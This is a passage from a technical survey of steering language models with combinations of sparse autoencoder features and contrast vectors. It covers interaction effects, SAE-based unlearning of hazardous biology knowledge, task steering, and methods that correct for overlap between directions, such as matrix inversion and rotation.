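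In the scoring example, the interaction corrected an answer. An unexpected improvement counts toward the residual in the same way as an unexpected loss. These directions are also meant to improve scores on MMLU-Pro, the test used here, so the experiment has no control prompts that could show off-target damage.

The experiment supports the more limited conclusion that each direction's effect on accuracy by itself is not enough to predict how well a combination will do, so anyone who wants to use several directions has to test the combination.

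### Removing a feature and adding its direction

The intervention method probably matters more than the benchmark, because removing a feature keeps it within its natural range, while strong steering pushes it far outside that range.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* shows that gradient-based predictions of steering effects quickly become inaccurate as the push grows. The researchers predicted how steering would change the log-probability of the right answer in GPT-2, two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. They then steered with one feature at a time, at the last token of the prompt, and measured the change. With a push as large as the feature's highest observed activation, the measured effect differed from the prediction by more than half in 4% to 24% of cases, depending on the model. With a push five times as large, this happened in 65% to 74% of cases.

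Those figures probably understate the problem for ordinary steering. The researchers measured the effect as half the difference between a positive and a negative push, which cancels second-order curvature. Ordinary steering pushes in only one direction, so it could depart from the prediction sooner.

The failure of a straight-line prediction for one feature shows that the model's response curves strongly within a few multiples of the natural range, though this is not an interaction between features. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steer well beyond the natural range. The low residuals for removal were measured where the response is close to linear, so they can't rule out large interactions under strong steering.

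In the same study, the researchers also removed whole sets of features and split the gap between the actual effect and the straight-line prediction into two parts, one from the curvature of each feature's own effect and one from interactions between features. Interactions made up more than half of the gap in only one of the four models, Gemma-2-9B. A joint effect that differs from a gradient-based prediction may therefore have little to do with interactions. When the researchers scaled the removals down, the gap shrank roughly with the square of the scale in all four models, as a second-order expansion predicts.

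### Removing fifteen features may remove only one

Several other studies from 2026 remove sets of SAE features from language models. Differences in which features were active explain why their results appear contradictory.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) examines tasks that a model works out from examples in its prompt. Removing nine features selected for one such task cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine others, matched for how often and how strongly they are active, left accuracy at 93.6% on average. The effect is specific to the selected set, but the comparison doesn't include removing each feature alone, so it can't show whether the nine interact.

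*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. The researchers found features in GPT-2 that are active when a particular name is the right answer. Removing one of them lowered the model's preference for that name by 0.67 on average and had almost no effect on prompts with other names. With fifteen removed together, the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly. The paper attributes this to redundant pathways for the task.

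The experiment's design explains part of the result more simply than redundant pathways do, though such pathways may well exist. Each feature is active mainly for its own name, so on a typical prompt most of the fifteen are inactive and removing them does nothing. The experiment removes perhaps one or two active contributions at a time, however long the list is. Steering with the same fifteen directions would push along all of them on every prompt, so suppressing the features this way could do harm even if removing them does not.

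A single feature can also interact in opposite ways with different partners. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) measured pairwise synergy in Llama-3.2-1B between features from transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate a layer's computation. A feature for words beginning with J had a synergy of +0.156 with a later feature for given names. The researchers think the J feature strengthens the evidence that the word is a name. The J feature's synergy with a feature for the name "Jacob" was −0.375, probably because both carry the same evidence. A single figure for a whole set of features, such as the additivity residual, combines these positive and negative interactions.

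### Combined removals in a single-cell model

The strongest claim that feature effects overlap comes from outside language. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* studies Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer that treats a cell's genes as tokens and was trained on about 100 million cells. The study was exhaustive in removing single features, 4,065 of them at layer 5, but it tested just eight combinations of three features.

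Each triple has one SAE feature from layer 0, one from layer 5 and one from layer 11. In seven triples all three features belong to the same biological process, such as cell division, and the eighth mixes DNA repair with cell division. The experiment removed every single feature, every pair and all three, in 200 cells each, and measured how features at layer 17 changed. It summarised each triple's effect on each layer-17 feature as a redundancy ratio:

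R = |d(ABC)| / (|d(A)| + |d(B)| + |d(C)|)

Here d is Cohen's d, a mean change divided by a standard deviation. Ratios below 1 are subadditive and ratios above 1 are superadditive. Of 5,000 measured effects, 4,703 were subadditive (94.1%), 290 roughly additive (5.8%) and 7 superadditive (0.14%). The average ratio was 0.59 for triples from one process and 0.75 for the pairs within them.

The ratio is a flawed test of additivity because it ignores the signs of the effects, so these numbers do not settle the question for this model. If removing feature A raises a later feature by 1, removing feature B lowers it by 0.5, and the effects add exactly, then removing both raises it by 0.5. The ratio for the pair is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33, which would count as strong redundancy even though the effects are perfectly additive.

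Opposite signs probably don't fully explain why only 5.8% of the triples looked additive. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, traced the effects of removing single features in Geneformer and found that about 80% of the strong effects were decreases. If each of three effects independently has an 80% chance of being a decrease, all three have the same sign about half the time. Opposite signs alone would then leave about half of the triples looking additive. However, weaker effects may have more mixed signs.

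Dividing by a standard deviation could account for much of the rest. Suppose the study used the standard deviation of the change across cells, and two removals cause independent changes with the same mean and spread. Together they double the mean but multiply the spread by only √2. The joint d is then √2 times each separate one, so its ratio to their sum is √2/2, or 0.71, even though the changes add exactly. For three removals the ratio is 0.58. The reported averages of 0.75 and 0.59 are close to these values. This explanation depends on which standard deviation the study used, but recomputing the interactions from the raw, signed changes would settle whether it is right.

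### Subadditive damage is not evidence of stand-ins

The study's explanation for the subadditivity, if the effect is real, is that each feature carries a redundant copy of information about its process. If this means the copies can stand in for one another, it would explain why a recipe survives the suppression of any one feature, but it would also make the combined damage superadditive, as in the toy function min(1, a + b).

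GPT-2-small has spare heads for name completion. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing the three main heads together lowers the model's preference for the right name by 0.28, and removing their eight backups together lowers it by 0.30. Each figure is slightly less than the sum of the single-head effects within its group. Only removing both groups produces the large superadditive loss. The backups take over gradually: as the researchers turned the main heads down from full strength to zero, the extra loss from removing a backup rose steadily from 0.047 to 0.104.

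In Geneformer, by contrast, removing the third feature of a triple after the other two typically adds almost nothing, with medians between 0.006 and 0.184 across the triples. If the third feature were a backup for the other two, removing it should do the most harm when they are already gone.

A chain fits these results better. The features in a triple come from successive layers, and Kendiukhov reports strong links between such features. Removing a DNA-damage feature at layer 0 sharply lowers a DNA-damage feature at layer 5, and removing that one lowers a cell-division feature at layer 17. Once an early feature is removed, a later one has less left to contribute, so removing it as well changes little. Joint removals can therefore be subadditive even when each feature is necessary and none can replace another. Kendiukhov interprets the many decreases after single removals as a sign that features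 carry necessary rather than redundant information.

The Geneformer experiment has limited relevance to broken recipes. Geneformer doesn't write text, and the experiment measures changes in internal features, not output quality. It also removes features at three different layers and never pushes one below zero. The results neither support nor count against the idea that philosophy features in Qwen substitute for one another while the model writes a recipe, because features at the same layer of a language model could do so whatever happens between layers in a model of cells. Testing this in Qwen would require removing the three features, one by one and together, on the recipe prompt. Since many of the top-ranked Qwen features are almost inactive on that prompt, these removals might well change nothing, and the damage from steering would then need another explanation.

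## Feature sets in unlearning and task steering

Researchers who steer with SAE features for a practical purpose often combine more than three. They have done this to make a model forget hazardous biology, to make it answer from a document rather than from what it learned in training, and to improve its answers in languages such as Thai. Several of these studies vary the number of features, and some also test unrelated abilities. But the researchers were looking for a set that works, so they usually changed the choice of features, their number and the steering strength together.

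### Negative clamping of biology features

Machine unlearning means removing particular knowledge from a trained model while leaving its other abilities intact. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, tried this by suppressing SAE features in the chat versions of two small Google models, the first-generation Gemma-2B and the newer Gemma-2-2B. They wanted the models to fail WMDP-bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. To exclude lucky guesses, they tested only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options, which left 172 questions for Gemma-2B.

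To choose features for Gemma-2-2B, they counted how often each one was active on text about biological weapons and on Wikipedia articles. They discarded features that were active on more than about 1% of Wikipedia tokens, ranked the rest by how often they were active on the weapons text, and took the top 10, 20 or 50.

The intervention was a conditional clamp that set a chosen feature's activation to a fixed negative value −v where the feature was active and left it at zero where it was inactive. In the notation used earlier, the clamp adds −(v + a)·w when a is above zero and nothing otherwise. Clamping a biology feature therefore has no effect on a recipe where that feature is inactive, whereas Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's method subtracts the full vector at every token. The clamp can cause off-target damage only when unrelated text activates one of the features.

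In Gemma-2B, a feature active on text about natural selection and adaptation had to be clamped far below zero to change the model's answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. With the feature clamped to zero, the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99. Between −18 and −20, it switched to a wrong answer with equally high probability. Those values are almost twice the magnitude of the feature's highest activation on the biology questions, which was 10.9. Accuracy on unrelated questions did not fall until the clamp passed −30.

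Some other single features did more harm. Farrell and colleagues clamped randomly chosen features that were active on the same question. Some had no effect on the answer, while others changed it and caused large side effects.

### Ten, twenty and fifty features

Farrell and colleagues measured the side effects of feature sets by testing the model on MMLU questions from four unrelated subjects, such as geography and US history, and by measuring how much worse it predicted 50,000 tokens of ordinary web text. In Gemma-2-2B, sets of ten features damaged web-text prediction less than sets of 20 or 50. The number of features made no clear difference on the MMLU questions. The study therefore gives only mixed support to the idea that larger sets do more off-target damage.

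Even the result on web text can be explained without any interaction between features. With a different selection method, the researchers often found that 3% to 5% of candidate features greatly worsened the model's prediction of web text without helping it forget. If 4% of features are like this and nobody screens them out, the chance that a set of k features contains at least one is 1 − 0.96ᵏ. That is 34% for ten features, 56% for 20 and 87% for 50. These figures are only illustrative, because the share of harmful features may differ between selection methods. A larger set also tends to have more features active at the same token, which makes the total change to the model's activations larger.

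Farrell and colleagues compared SAE clamping with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes a few layers so that hazardous text produces scrambled activity while ordinary text produces nearly the same activity as before. The two methods were about equally effective at unlearning in Gemma-2-2B. SAE clamping reduced accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions more than RMU did, but appeared to do less damage on web text. They concluded that SAE training or the method of intervention would have to change a great deal before SAE-based unlearning could succeed.

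They also tested whether the direction of the push mattered, by still using the ten biology features to decide when to intervene but pushing along the decoder directions of ten randomly chosen features. In Gemma-2-2B, this produced much less forgetting and more damage on web text. In Gemma-2B, the random directions worked just as well as the biology features' own directions, so a large push in almost any direction may be enough to spoil that model's answers whenever biology comes up. The Gemma-2-2B result agrees with the random-direction controls on joint steering, but the Gemma-2B result shows that direction won't necessarily matter in a new model.

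### Features shared with other knowledge

Unlearning researchers have since looked for the cause of side effects in individual features. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, used TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. They fine-tuned small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on all the authors and then tried to make each model forget some of them. With an ordinary SAE, the features that carried information about an author to be forgotten also carried a lot of information that the model needed for the others.

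They score a feature's selectivity as its average contribution on the target author divided by its average contribution on background text. In an ordinary SAE trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the five most selective features for an author had an average score of about 1.9, so they contributed about half as much on background text as on the target. They attribute this partly to the SAE's training objective, which rewards reconstructing whatever varies most. At one layer of the Qwen model, the three main directions of variation in background text had 329 times the variance of the three main directions left in the target text after removing the background ones.

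Their method, SCALPEL, trains the SAE to give similar codes to different phrasings of facts about the same author, and different codes to background text. This raised the average selectivity to 24.5. For the same amount of forgetting, SCALPEL preserved more of the models' other abilities than an ordinary SAE did, and its results were competitive with RMU's.

Zehavi and colleagues also prove a limit on how far their method moves the activity on background text. If they subtract α times the contribution of each selected feature, then

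average size of the push ≤ α × (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ)

where mᵢ is the average size of feature i's contribution on background text. Every added feature raises this limit, but a highly selective one raises it very little. Near-orthogonal contributions add up to less than the limit when several are active at once. The formula limits only the size of the push, though, and says nothing about how the later layers respond to it.

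An experiment with single features supports the emphasis on selectivity. The researchers steered with 50 author-feature pairs, one at a time and at a range of strengths. For the same amount of forgetting, the more selective features generally preserved more of the model's other knowledge. Poorly chosen features therefore do off-target damage on their own. The researchers did not test whether a set of features does more damage than its members' separate effects would predict.

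Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, tested whether a larger dictionary separates knowledge better. They trained SAEs with about 4,000 to 64,000 features on three GPT-2 models and Llama-3.2-1B, again using TOFU. They measured selectivity as the rise in loss on the authors to be forgotten divided by the rise on the other authors. Going from the smallest to the largest dictionary raised this ratio from 1.08 to 5.52 in GPT-2 Large and from 3.08 to 6.06 in Llama, but lowered it from 2.34 to 2.03 in GPT-2 Small.

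In Llama, the largest dictionary gave a better ratio than the smallest but did more damage. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, rose by 3.0 on the authors to be kept with the smallest dictionary and by 23.8 with the largest. The ratio improved because the rise on the authors to be forgotten grew even faster, from 8.2 to 132.7.

Hatua and colleagues suppressed 50, 100, 200 or 500 features at a time but do not report results separately for each number. Their method scales activations down towards zero and never below it. The large effects seem to conflict with the result on the antibiotic question, where setting one feature to zero did nothing. The difference may be because they suppressed many more features, or because they ran the model on the SAE's reconstruction, which harms performance by itself. Comparing the suppressed model with one that runs on the reconstruction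 with no features suppressed would separate the two causes.

### Adding more features to a task vector

In task steering, researchers usually rank features by how differently they behave on good and bad examples and steer with the top k. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) varied k from 100 to 1,500 for four ranking methods. They tested Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B on following a document that contradicts the model's memory, changing the sentiment of text, and avoiding toxic language. As k increased, the success rate usually rose quickly at first and then levelled off or fell, and no method kept improving.

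They also compared different feature sets for avoiding toxic language with Gemma-2-2B. Using ten times as many features lowered the success rate by 1.4 to 3.3 percentage points, depending on the ranking method. Using only a smaller core lowered it by 1.9 to 5.0 points, so a smaller set isn't always better.

Liu and colleagues attribute the levelling off to features with weak or negative effects. This is plausible, because few of *CorrSteer*'s features for Llama improved MMLU-Pro accuracy on their own. The way they build the steering vector may also contribute. They weight each direction by the feature's average activation, so adding even many rarely or weakly active features hardly changes the vector. Neither explanation requires the features to interact.

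They also tested 32 sets of 100 features, each made up of the top 50 and 50 others chosen at random from ranks 50 to 150. Some of these sets did better than the top 100, which they took as further evidence. This evidence is weak, because the best of 32 noisy results will often beat a single result even if all the sets are equally good.

For each core feature, their own method deliberately adds others with similar decoder directions, at a reduced weight. In the tests on toxic language with Gemma-2-2B, the average cosine between a core feature and its added neighbours was above 0.24, higher than any cosine in Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's joint sets. Adding neighbours raised the success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking method, by 0.02 to 4.5 points. Overlap can therefore help when the features serve the same purpose, though some of the gain may come from the longer steering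 vector.

The text also stayed fairly fluent, according to an automatic score based on short word sequences. On the prompts about toxic language, Gemma-2-2B scored about 4.0 with steering and 4.1 without. In Llama-2-7B, steering sentiment with one of the methods lowered the score from 4.4 to 4.0. These results are evidence that steering with many features does not necessarily break the text. However, the score may miss varied nonsense, as the diversity ratio does, and the researchers measured it only on the steered tasks, not on unrelated control prompts.

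Wang and Koehn (2026), in *Strengthening Target-Language Features*, studied much smaller sets. They steered Gemma-3-12B with features associated with the language of the question, adding the steering vector at layer 47, only at the last token of the prompt. In their main test, XCOPA, the model chooses which of two sentences is the more plausible cause or effect of a third. With three features, average accuracy across nine languages rose from 54.5% to 65.8%.

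They tuned the strength again for each number of features, which makes this one of the fairer comparisons of set size:

| Number of features | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy | 67.78% | 69.44% | 69.44% | 69.33% | 69.33% |

The validation set has 900 questions, so the gain from the second feature is only 15 more correct answers. Features beyond the second made almost no difference.

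When Wang and Koehn removed the top-ranked feature from the set of three and kept everything else fixed, average accuracy fell only from 65.8% to 65.5%, but accuracy in some languages changed much more. It rose by 10.5 points in Estonian (95% interval 5 to 16) and 6 points in Tamil, and fell by 7.25 points in Thai and 5.5 points in Chinese.

The Estonian result probably means that the top-ranked feature either lowers accuracy in Estonian by itself or interferes with the other two. Testing it alone in Estonian would show which. The length of the full vector alone is unlikely to explain the result, because the researchers had already tried smaller strengths, which shorten the whole vector, and chose a fairly large one.

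Wang and Koehn compute the steering vector by running negated feature values through the SAE's decoder and negating the result. Since the decoder adds a constant b, the vector is the weighted sum of the feature directions minus b. Part of the vector is therefore the same whichever features they select, which may help explain why the number of features matters so little. They do not compare their results with steering by the constant alone.

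In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) combined features for a single concept to try to reproduce Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration with Llama-3.1-8B. He first used one Eiffel Tower feature at layer 15. The best coefficient was 8.5, a little over half the typical length of the residual stream at that layer. Language models graded the answers from 0 to 2, and the steered model scored 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. A model that was only told to mention the tower scored 1.55 for fluency, so steering with a single well-labelled feature can harm the text considerably.

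Louapre then found 19 features for the tower and chose eight of them, spread over four middle layers. He thought that activating one feature without the features that usually accompany it might reduce fluency, so using several together could help. An automatic search tuned the strengths of two features and then of all eight. The combinations gave only a marginal benefit over one well-chosen feature. Because such a search can lower the strength of any feature that does harm, this result is better evidence of how little the extra features offered than of how much damage they would do at full strength.

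### Single features that beat the whole set

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) make the clearest comparison between single features and a large set in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*. They gave models documents in which a false answer replaced the original answer to a question, and steered the models to follow the document instead of their memory. In layers 30 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, steering with some single features changed more answers than SPARE, an earlier method that may select more than 50 features in one layer and steers with all of them.

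The apparent interference between features could have a simpler explanation in how the researchers counted successes. They used questions on which the model was ignoring the document, and counted how many answers steering corrected. A feature that makes the document's answer less likely would correct nothing when steered alone, just like a feature with no effect. In a set, however, it would cancel part of what the useful features do. A single feature can therefore beat the set even if all the effects on the model's scores add up.

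Steering strength also differed. Zhang and colleagues steered single Gemma features at twice their highest recorded activation, while SPARE sets its strengths differently and also removes features that favour the model's memory. Zhang and colleagues found that the number of corrected answers rises with strength up to a peak and then falls, so the full set may also have done worse because it was steered too strongly.

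Zhang and colleagues steered with each candidate feature and recorded which features in the same and later layers became more active. They kept features that many others activated, assuming that the others' effects pass through them. For Gemma-2-9B on Macnoise, one of their two main datasets, this left eight features in layers 24 to 28. Steering with all eight at 0.9 times their highest activations corrected more answers than steering with any one of them at twice its highest activation. On the test questions, the steered model followed the document 75.8% of the time, compared with 43.0% for SPARE and 2.5% without steering.

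These eight features may be fairly similar. Zhang and colleagues found features in neighbouring layers that had high cosines with the most important feature, which is in layer 28. Adding that feature's vector at earlier layers also worked about as well as adding it at layer 28. Steering at several layers may therefore partly repeat the same intervention. They do not report the cosines between all the features they steer together.

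Large sets also transferred poorly to FaithEval, a harder test of the same skill whose documents support a false answer throughout. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B followed the document in 48.0% of cases. SPARE lowered this to 13.1% or 11.1%, depending on which dataset supplied the features, while the smaller sets raised it to about 60%.

### Steering one token or every token

Zhang and colleagues normally add their vectors only at the last token of the prompt. To check for side effects, they also steered at every token, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen do. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MMLU, with the features selected on Macnoise.

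| Model and method | GSM8K, last token | MMLU, last token | MMLU, every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, unsteered | 62.6% | 69.6% | 69.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, SPARE | 53.0% | 68.9% | 23.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, small set | 61.0% | 69.6% | 67.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, unsteered | 38.2% | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, SPARE | 33.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, small set | 35.7% | 64.2% | 63.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unsteered | 40.9% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
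| Llama-3.1-8B, SPARE | 37.8% | 64.3% | 30.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, small set | 37.8% | 64.2% | 62.5% |

Steering at every token with the large sets destroyed nearly all of the general knowledge that MMLU measures, bringing the models' scores close to the 25% expected from guessing. The models also produced fragments of web addresses. Among the applied studies, this is the closest parallel to the broken recipes. The same sets barely changed MMLU scores when applied at one token, so a good score with one-token steering is poor evidence that a set is safe to use throughout a text.

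With the small sets, several features could be steered at every token with little loss, at least on multiple-choice questions. But the collapse under SPARE may not have been caused by the number of features, because the two methods also differ in their features, layers and strengths, and Zhang and colleagues had chosen the strengths for steering at the last token. They also did not compare either set with random vectors of the same size.

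Two of their own sets for Gemma-2-9B are more comparable, because they share six features and use the same multiple of each feature's highest activation. The set of eight features selected on Macnoise lowered MMLU accuracy by 2.5 points when applied at every token, and the set of eleven selected on their other main dataset lowered it by 9.4 points. But the larger set's coefficients also add up to 31% more, so the two sets differ in total steering strength as well as in number of features.

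## Combining other steering vectors and correcting their overlap

Researchers can also build steering vectors from contrasting examples, without an SAE. For a formal tone, they have the model answer the same questions twice, once told to write formally and once told to avoid formality. They average the activity at one layer over each set of answers and subtract the second average from the first. The subject matter largely cancels out because the questions are the same, leaving the difference between formal and informal answers. That difference may contain more than the trait, so vectors for related traits often overlap far more than the SAE features in the joint steering experiments.

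### Two traits at once

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) made vectors for 36 writing traits, such as sarcasm and rhetorical questions. They tuned each vector's layer and strength separately, then applied two vectors together in several ways. A language model scored the outputs from 0 to 100 for coherence and for how clearly they showed each trait. The table gives the average score for the two traits.

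| Method | Traits, Qwen2.5-7B | Coherence, Qwen2.5-7B | Traits, Llama-3.1-8B | Coherence, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the vectors perpendicular, then add | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Add each at a different layer | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Average the tuned vectors | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Average unit vectors, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Average unit vectors, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

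With every method, the average trait score was 15.7 to 40.1 points lower than when steering for one trait at a time. One trait also often dominated the other. With unit vectors at layer 20 in Qwen, for example, the two traits scored 63.0 and 49.7.

The top row is the closest to a test of orthogonality. The researchers removed from the second vector its component along the first, then added both at their tuned strengths. Coherence was still poor, so making two directions perpendicular does not make them safe to add at full strength. The test is imperfect because when two traits had different best layers, the researchers added each vector at its own layer.

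Averaging the tuned vectors uses the same fallback, so the difference between those two rows comes from pairs that share a layer. Averaging halves both vectors but doesn't remove their overlap. With averaging, coherence was 9 to 11 points higher than with perpendicular vectors, and the traits scored only 1 to 4 points lower. The standard errors for coherence are about 4 points, so this is only modest evidence that shortening the vectors helps more than removing their overlap.

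Averaging unit vectors also limits the length of the combined vector. The average of n perpendicular unit vectors has length 1/√n, so with a fixed coefficient, the steering vector gets shorter as traits are added. As Subbiah and colleagues increased the number of traits to four, coherence under this method rose, but the traits became weaker. With four traits, most methods had no positive effect on the traits.

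Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*. They combined a vector for a target language with one for brevity in four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The cosine between the two vectors was close to zero in most layers and slightly positive in late ones. They added the language vector at an early layer and the brevity vector at a middle one. They scored the answers on language, brevity and relevance, then combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one score is low.

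The combination worked for most languages in Qwen2.5-14B. In general, though, it did worse than asking the model for a short answer in the target language, and results varied widely between languages. One Llama-3.1-8B answer that the paper lists as a success is a short German text with two grammatical errors ("Kein Infektion" and "Kein Krankheit" should both begin with "Keine"). The experiment shows that near-orthogonal vectors can have their intended effects together, but it doesn't show that they do so without loss.

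Kang and colleagues suggest that near-orthogonality may be a prerequisite for combining vectors, partly because another pair with cosines even closer to zero combined more reliably. Even if they are right, near-orthogonality doesn't guarantee that vectors will combine well. Because the vectors were applied at different layers, the result is also harder to compare with joint steering at a single layer. Using separate layers doesn't by itself keep the text coherent, as the second row of the table shows.

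### Inverting the matrix of inner products

If overlap is the problem, it can be removed exactly from the readings at the steered layer. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) developed the method in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* for vectors that make answers about climate change emphasise one of four values: scientific accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, or the interests of future generations. In Llama-3.2-3B, the cosines between these vectors ranged from 0.54 to 0.87, mostly because all four contained a general shift towards opinionated writing. Steering towards one value therefore also steered towards the others, which the researchers call spillover.

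To correct this, they put the unit directions in the columns of a matrix D and compute the matrix of their inner products, G = DᵀD. It has ones on the diagonal and the cosines everywhere else. Adding the directions with coefficients α moves the readings along them by Gα. To move the readings by chosen amounts w, they solve Gα = w, which gives

α = G⁻¹w

Suppose two directions have a cosine of 0.8, and we want to raise the first reading by 1 and leave the second unchanged. The formula gives coefficients of 2.78 and −2.22. The first reading then moves by 2.78 − 0.8 × 2.22 = 1, and the second by 0.8 × 2.78 − 2.22 = 0. The corrected push has length 1.67, compared with 1 for the first direction alone, so separating overlapping directions can require a longer push.

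A language model judged whether each steered answer emphasised a value more than the unsteered answer did. Pan and colleagues define the net effect as the win rate on the targeted value minus the average win rate on the other three. The correction raised the net effect from 5.9% to 14.0%, mostly because the average on the other three values fell from 49.4% to 42.9%. The win rate on the targeted value rose only from 55.2% to 56.8%. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the correction added 2 to 5 points to the net effect.

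Those tests targeted one value at a time. When the researchers asked for two or three values together, the correction improved the net effect by 4.5 points, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The correction did worse than plain addition when the requested directions were nearly parallel. For social justice and future generations, whose directions have a cosine of 0.87, the net effect was 15.5% without the correction and 3.5% with it.

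The correction did not help when there was little overlap to remove. The researchers also took directions from classifiers trained to detect which values a question involves. The cosines between these directions ranged from −0.12 to 0.21, and the correction lowered the net effect from 5.6% to 4.3%.

A result on medical ethics questions seems to contradict this. The correction raised the net effect from 2.5% to 14.2%, although the paper describes those directions as near-orthogonal. It bases that description on the condition number of G, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, which was 5.3. The ratio would be 1 for perpendicular directions and about 5.3 for four directions that all have a cosine of about 0.5 with one another. The medical ethics directions overlap less than the climate ones, but far more than the SAE features that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen combined.

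The correction made almost no difference to the quality of the writing. Average fluency, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 4.16 without steering, 3.98 with plain steering and 4.00 with the correction. The researchers had set the push at about 15% of the activation's length, whereas the joint push in Qwen3-1.7B was longer than the residual stream vector itself. Such a small push left little incoherence to repair, so the experiment can't show whether the correction would prevent it.

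Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, ran a small test with two directions. One describes how the model's activity changes when a user disputes a correct answer without giving evidence, and the other how it changes when the user supplies evidence against a wrong answer. Their cosine was around 0.6. The researchers removed from each direction its projection on the other:

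v₁′ = v₁ − (v₁·v₂)v₂ and v₂′ = v₂ − (v₁·v₂)v₁

For two unit vectors, G⁻¹ gives these same directions, apart from their length. The researchers counted a setting as selective if the model gave in to unsupported pressure no more often than before and made better use of evidence. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, orthogonalisation raised the number of selective settings from 5 to 10 out of 36.

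This is weak evidence of a benefit. Even if the 36 settings were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The number fell from 2 to 1 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the best setting in Gemma-3-4B used the original directions. Most settings were still not selective after orthogonalisation, so overlap between the two directions was at most part of the problem.

### Why the correction cannot repair a near-orthogonal set

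The Gemma feature triple shows the limit of this approach most clearly, because its directions are almost perpendicular to begin with. Take three directions whose cosines are all 0.01. The matrix of inner products and its inverse are

| G | | | G⁻¹ | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.0002 | −0.0099 | −0.0099 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | −0.0099 | 1.0002 | −0.0099 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | −0.0099 | −0.0099 | 1.0002 |

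To move all three readings by 200, the correction uses a coefficient of 196 for each direction instead of 200. This shortens the total push from 350 to 343 without changing its direction. Gemma's cosines are not all equal, but they are all below 0.02 in size, so the correction can't change any coefficient by more than about 4%.

Such a small change to the push is very unlikely to prevent the damage that joint amplification does at a coefficient of 200, because that damage occurs with almost no overlap to correct. Reducing the total length of the push might prevent it, since the degeneration detector flagged nothing at half that coefficient, although each feature then also received only half the push.

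The correction would do more in Qwen3-1.7B, where the three directions overlap more. With a target of −500 for each reading, the three coefficients would shrink to between −348 and −469. The total push would turn by only about 6 degrees, but its length would fall from 955 to 789, about the length of the longest two-feature push. If the recipes improved, the shorter push could be the reason. A fair test would scale the corrected push back up to 955.

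Pan and colleagues point out that the correction can also protect directions outside the steered set, by including them in G and setting the desired movement along them to zero. In principle, this could help when three orthogonal features all overlap with a fourth that the model needs for recipes, but someone would first have to find that fourth feature. If it lay exactly along the sum of the other three, no push could raise all three without changing the fourth. The correction also can't protect a whole SAE dictionary, because G has no inverse when there are more directions than dimensions.

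### Rotating instead of adding

Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, deal with length as well as overlap, by replacing most of the addition with a rotation. They start with two axes for each trait. One is its contrast vector, and the other is the main way in which the contrasting pairs differ from one another beyond that average. The method then works as follows:

1. Combine the axes of all the chosen traits into one subspace and find perpendicular axes for it. Three traits give at most six dimensions.
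2. At each new token, split the activity h into a part inside this subspace, h_in, and the remainder, h_out.
3. Measure how far h extends along each trait's contrast vector. Ignore traits that already have a positive reading, and give the others more weight the more negative their readings are.
4. Add the contrast vectors with these weights and scale the sum to length one. This is the target direction t.
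5. Turn the inside part to point along t without changing its length, and put the remainder back.

The result is

h′ = ‖h_in‖·t + h_out

Because the two parts are perpendicular, h′ is exactly as long as h. The rotation can't move h by more than twice the length of h_in, however many traits are involved. If h has only a small component in the subspace, the rotation has little effect, so the researchers usually add a small vector afterwards, called a boost, which can change the length.

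They tested the method on conversational tones, such as casual or expert, and on personality traits, such as humour or deception. In Llama-3.2-3B, the cosines between the tone vectors ranged from −0.45 to 0.46 at the layer they examined. Those between the trait vectors were mostly small. The table gives results for three attributes at once. Attribute scores range from 0 to 10, and coherence scores, in brackets, range from 0 to 100.

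| | Unsteered | Plain addition | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tones, Llama-3.2-3B | 5.22 (90.9) | 5.49 (86.1) | 5.79 (88.0) |
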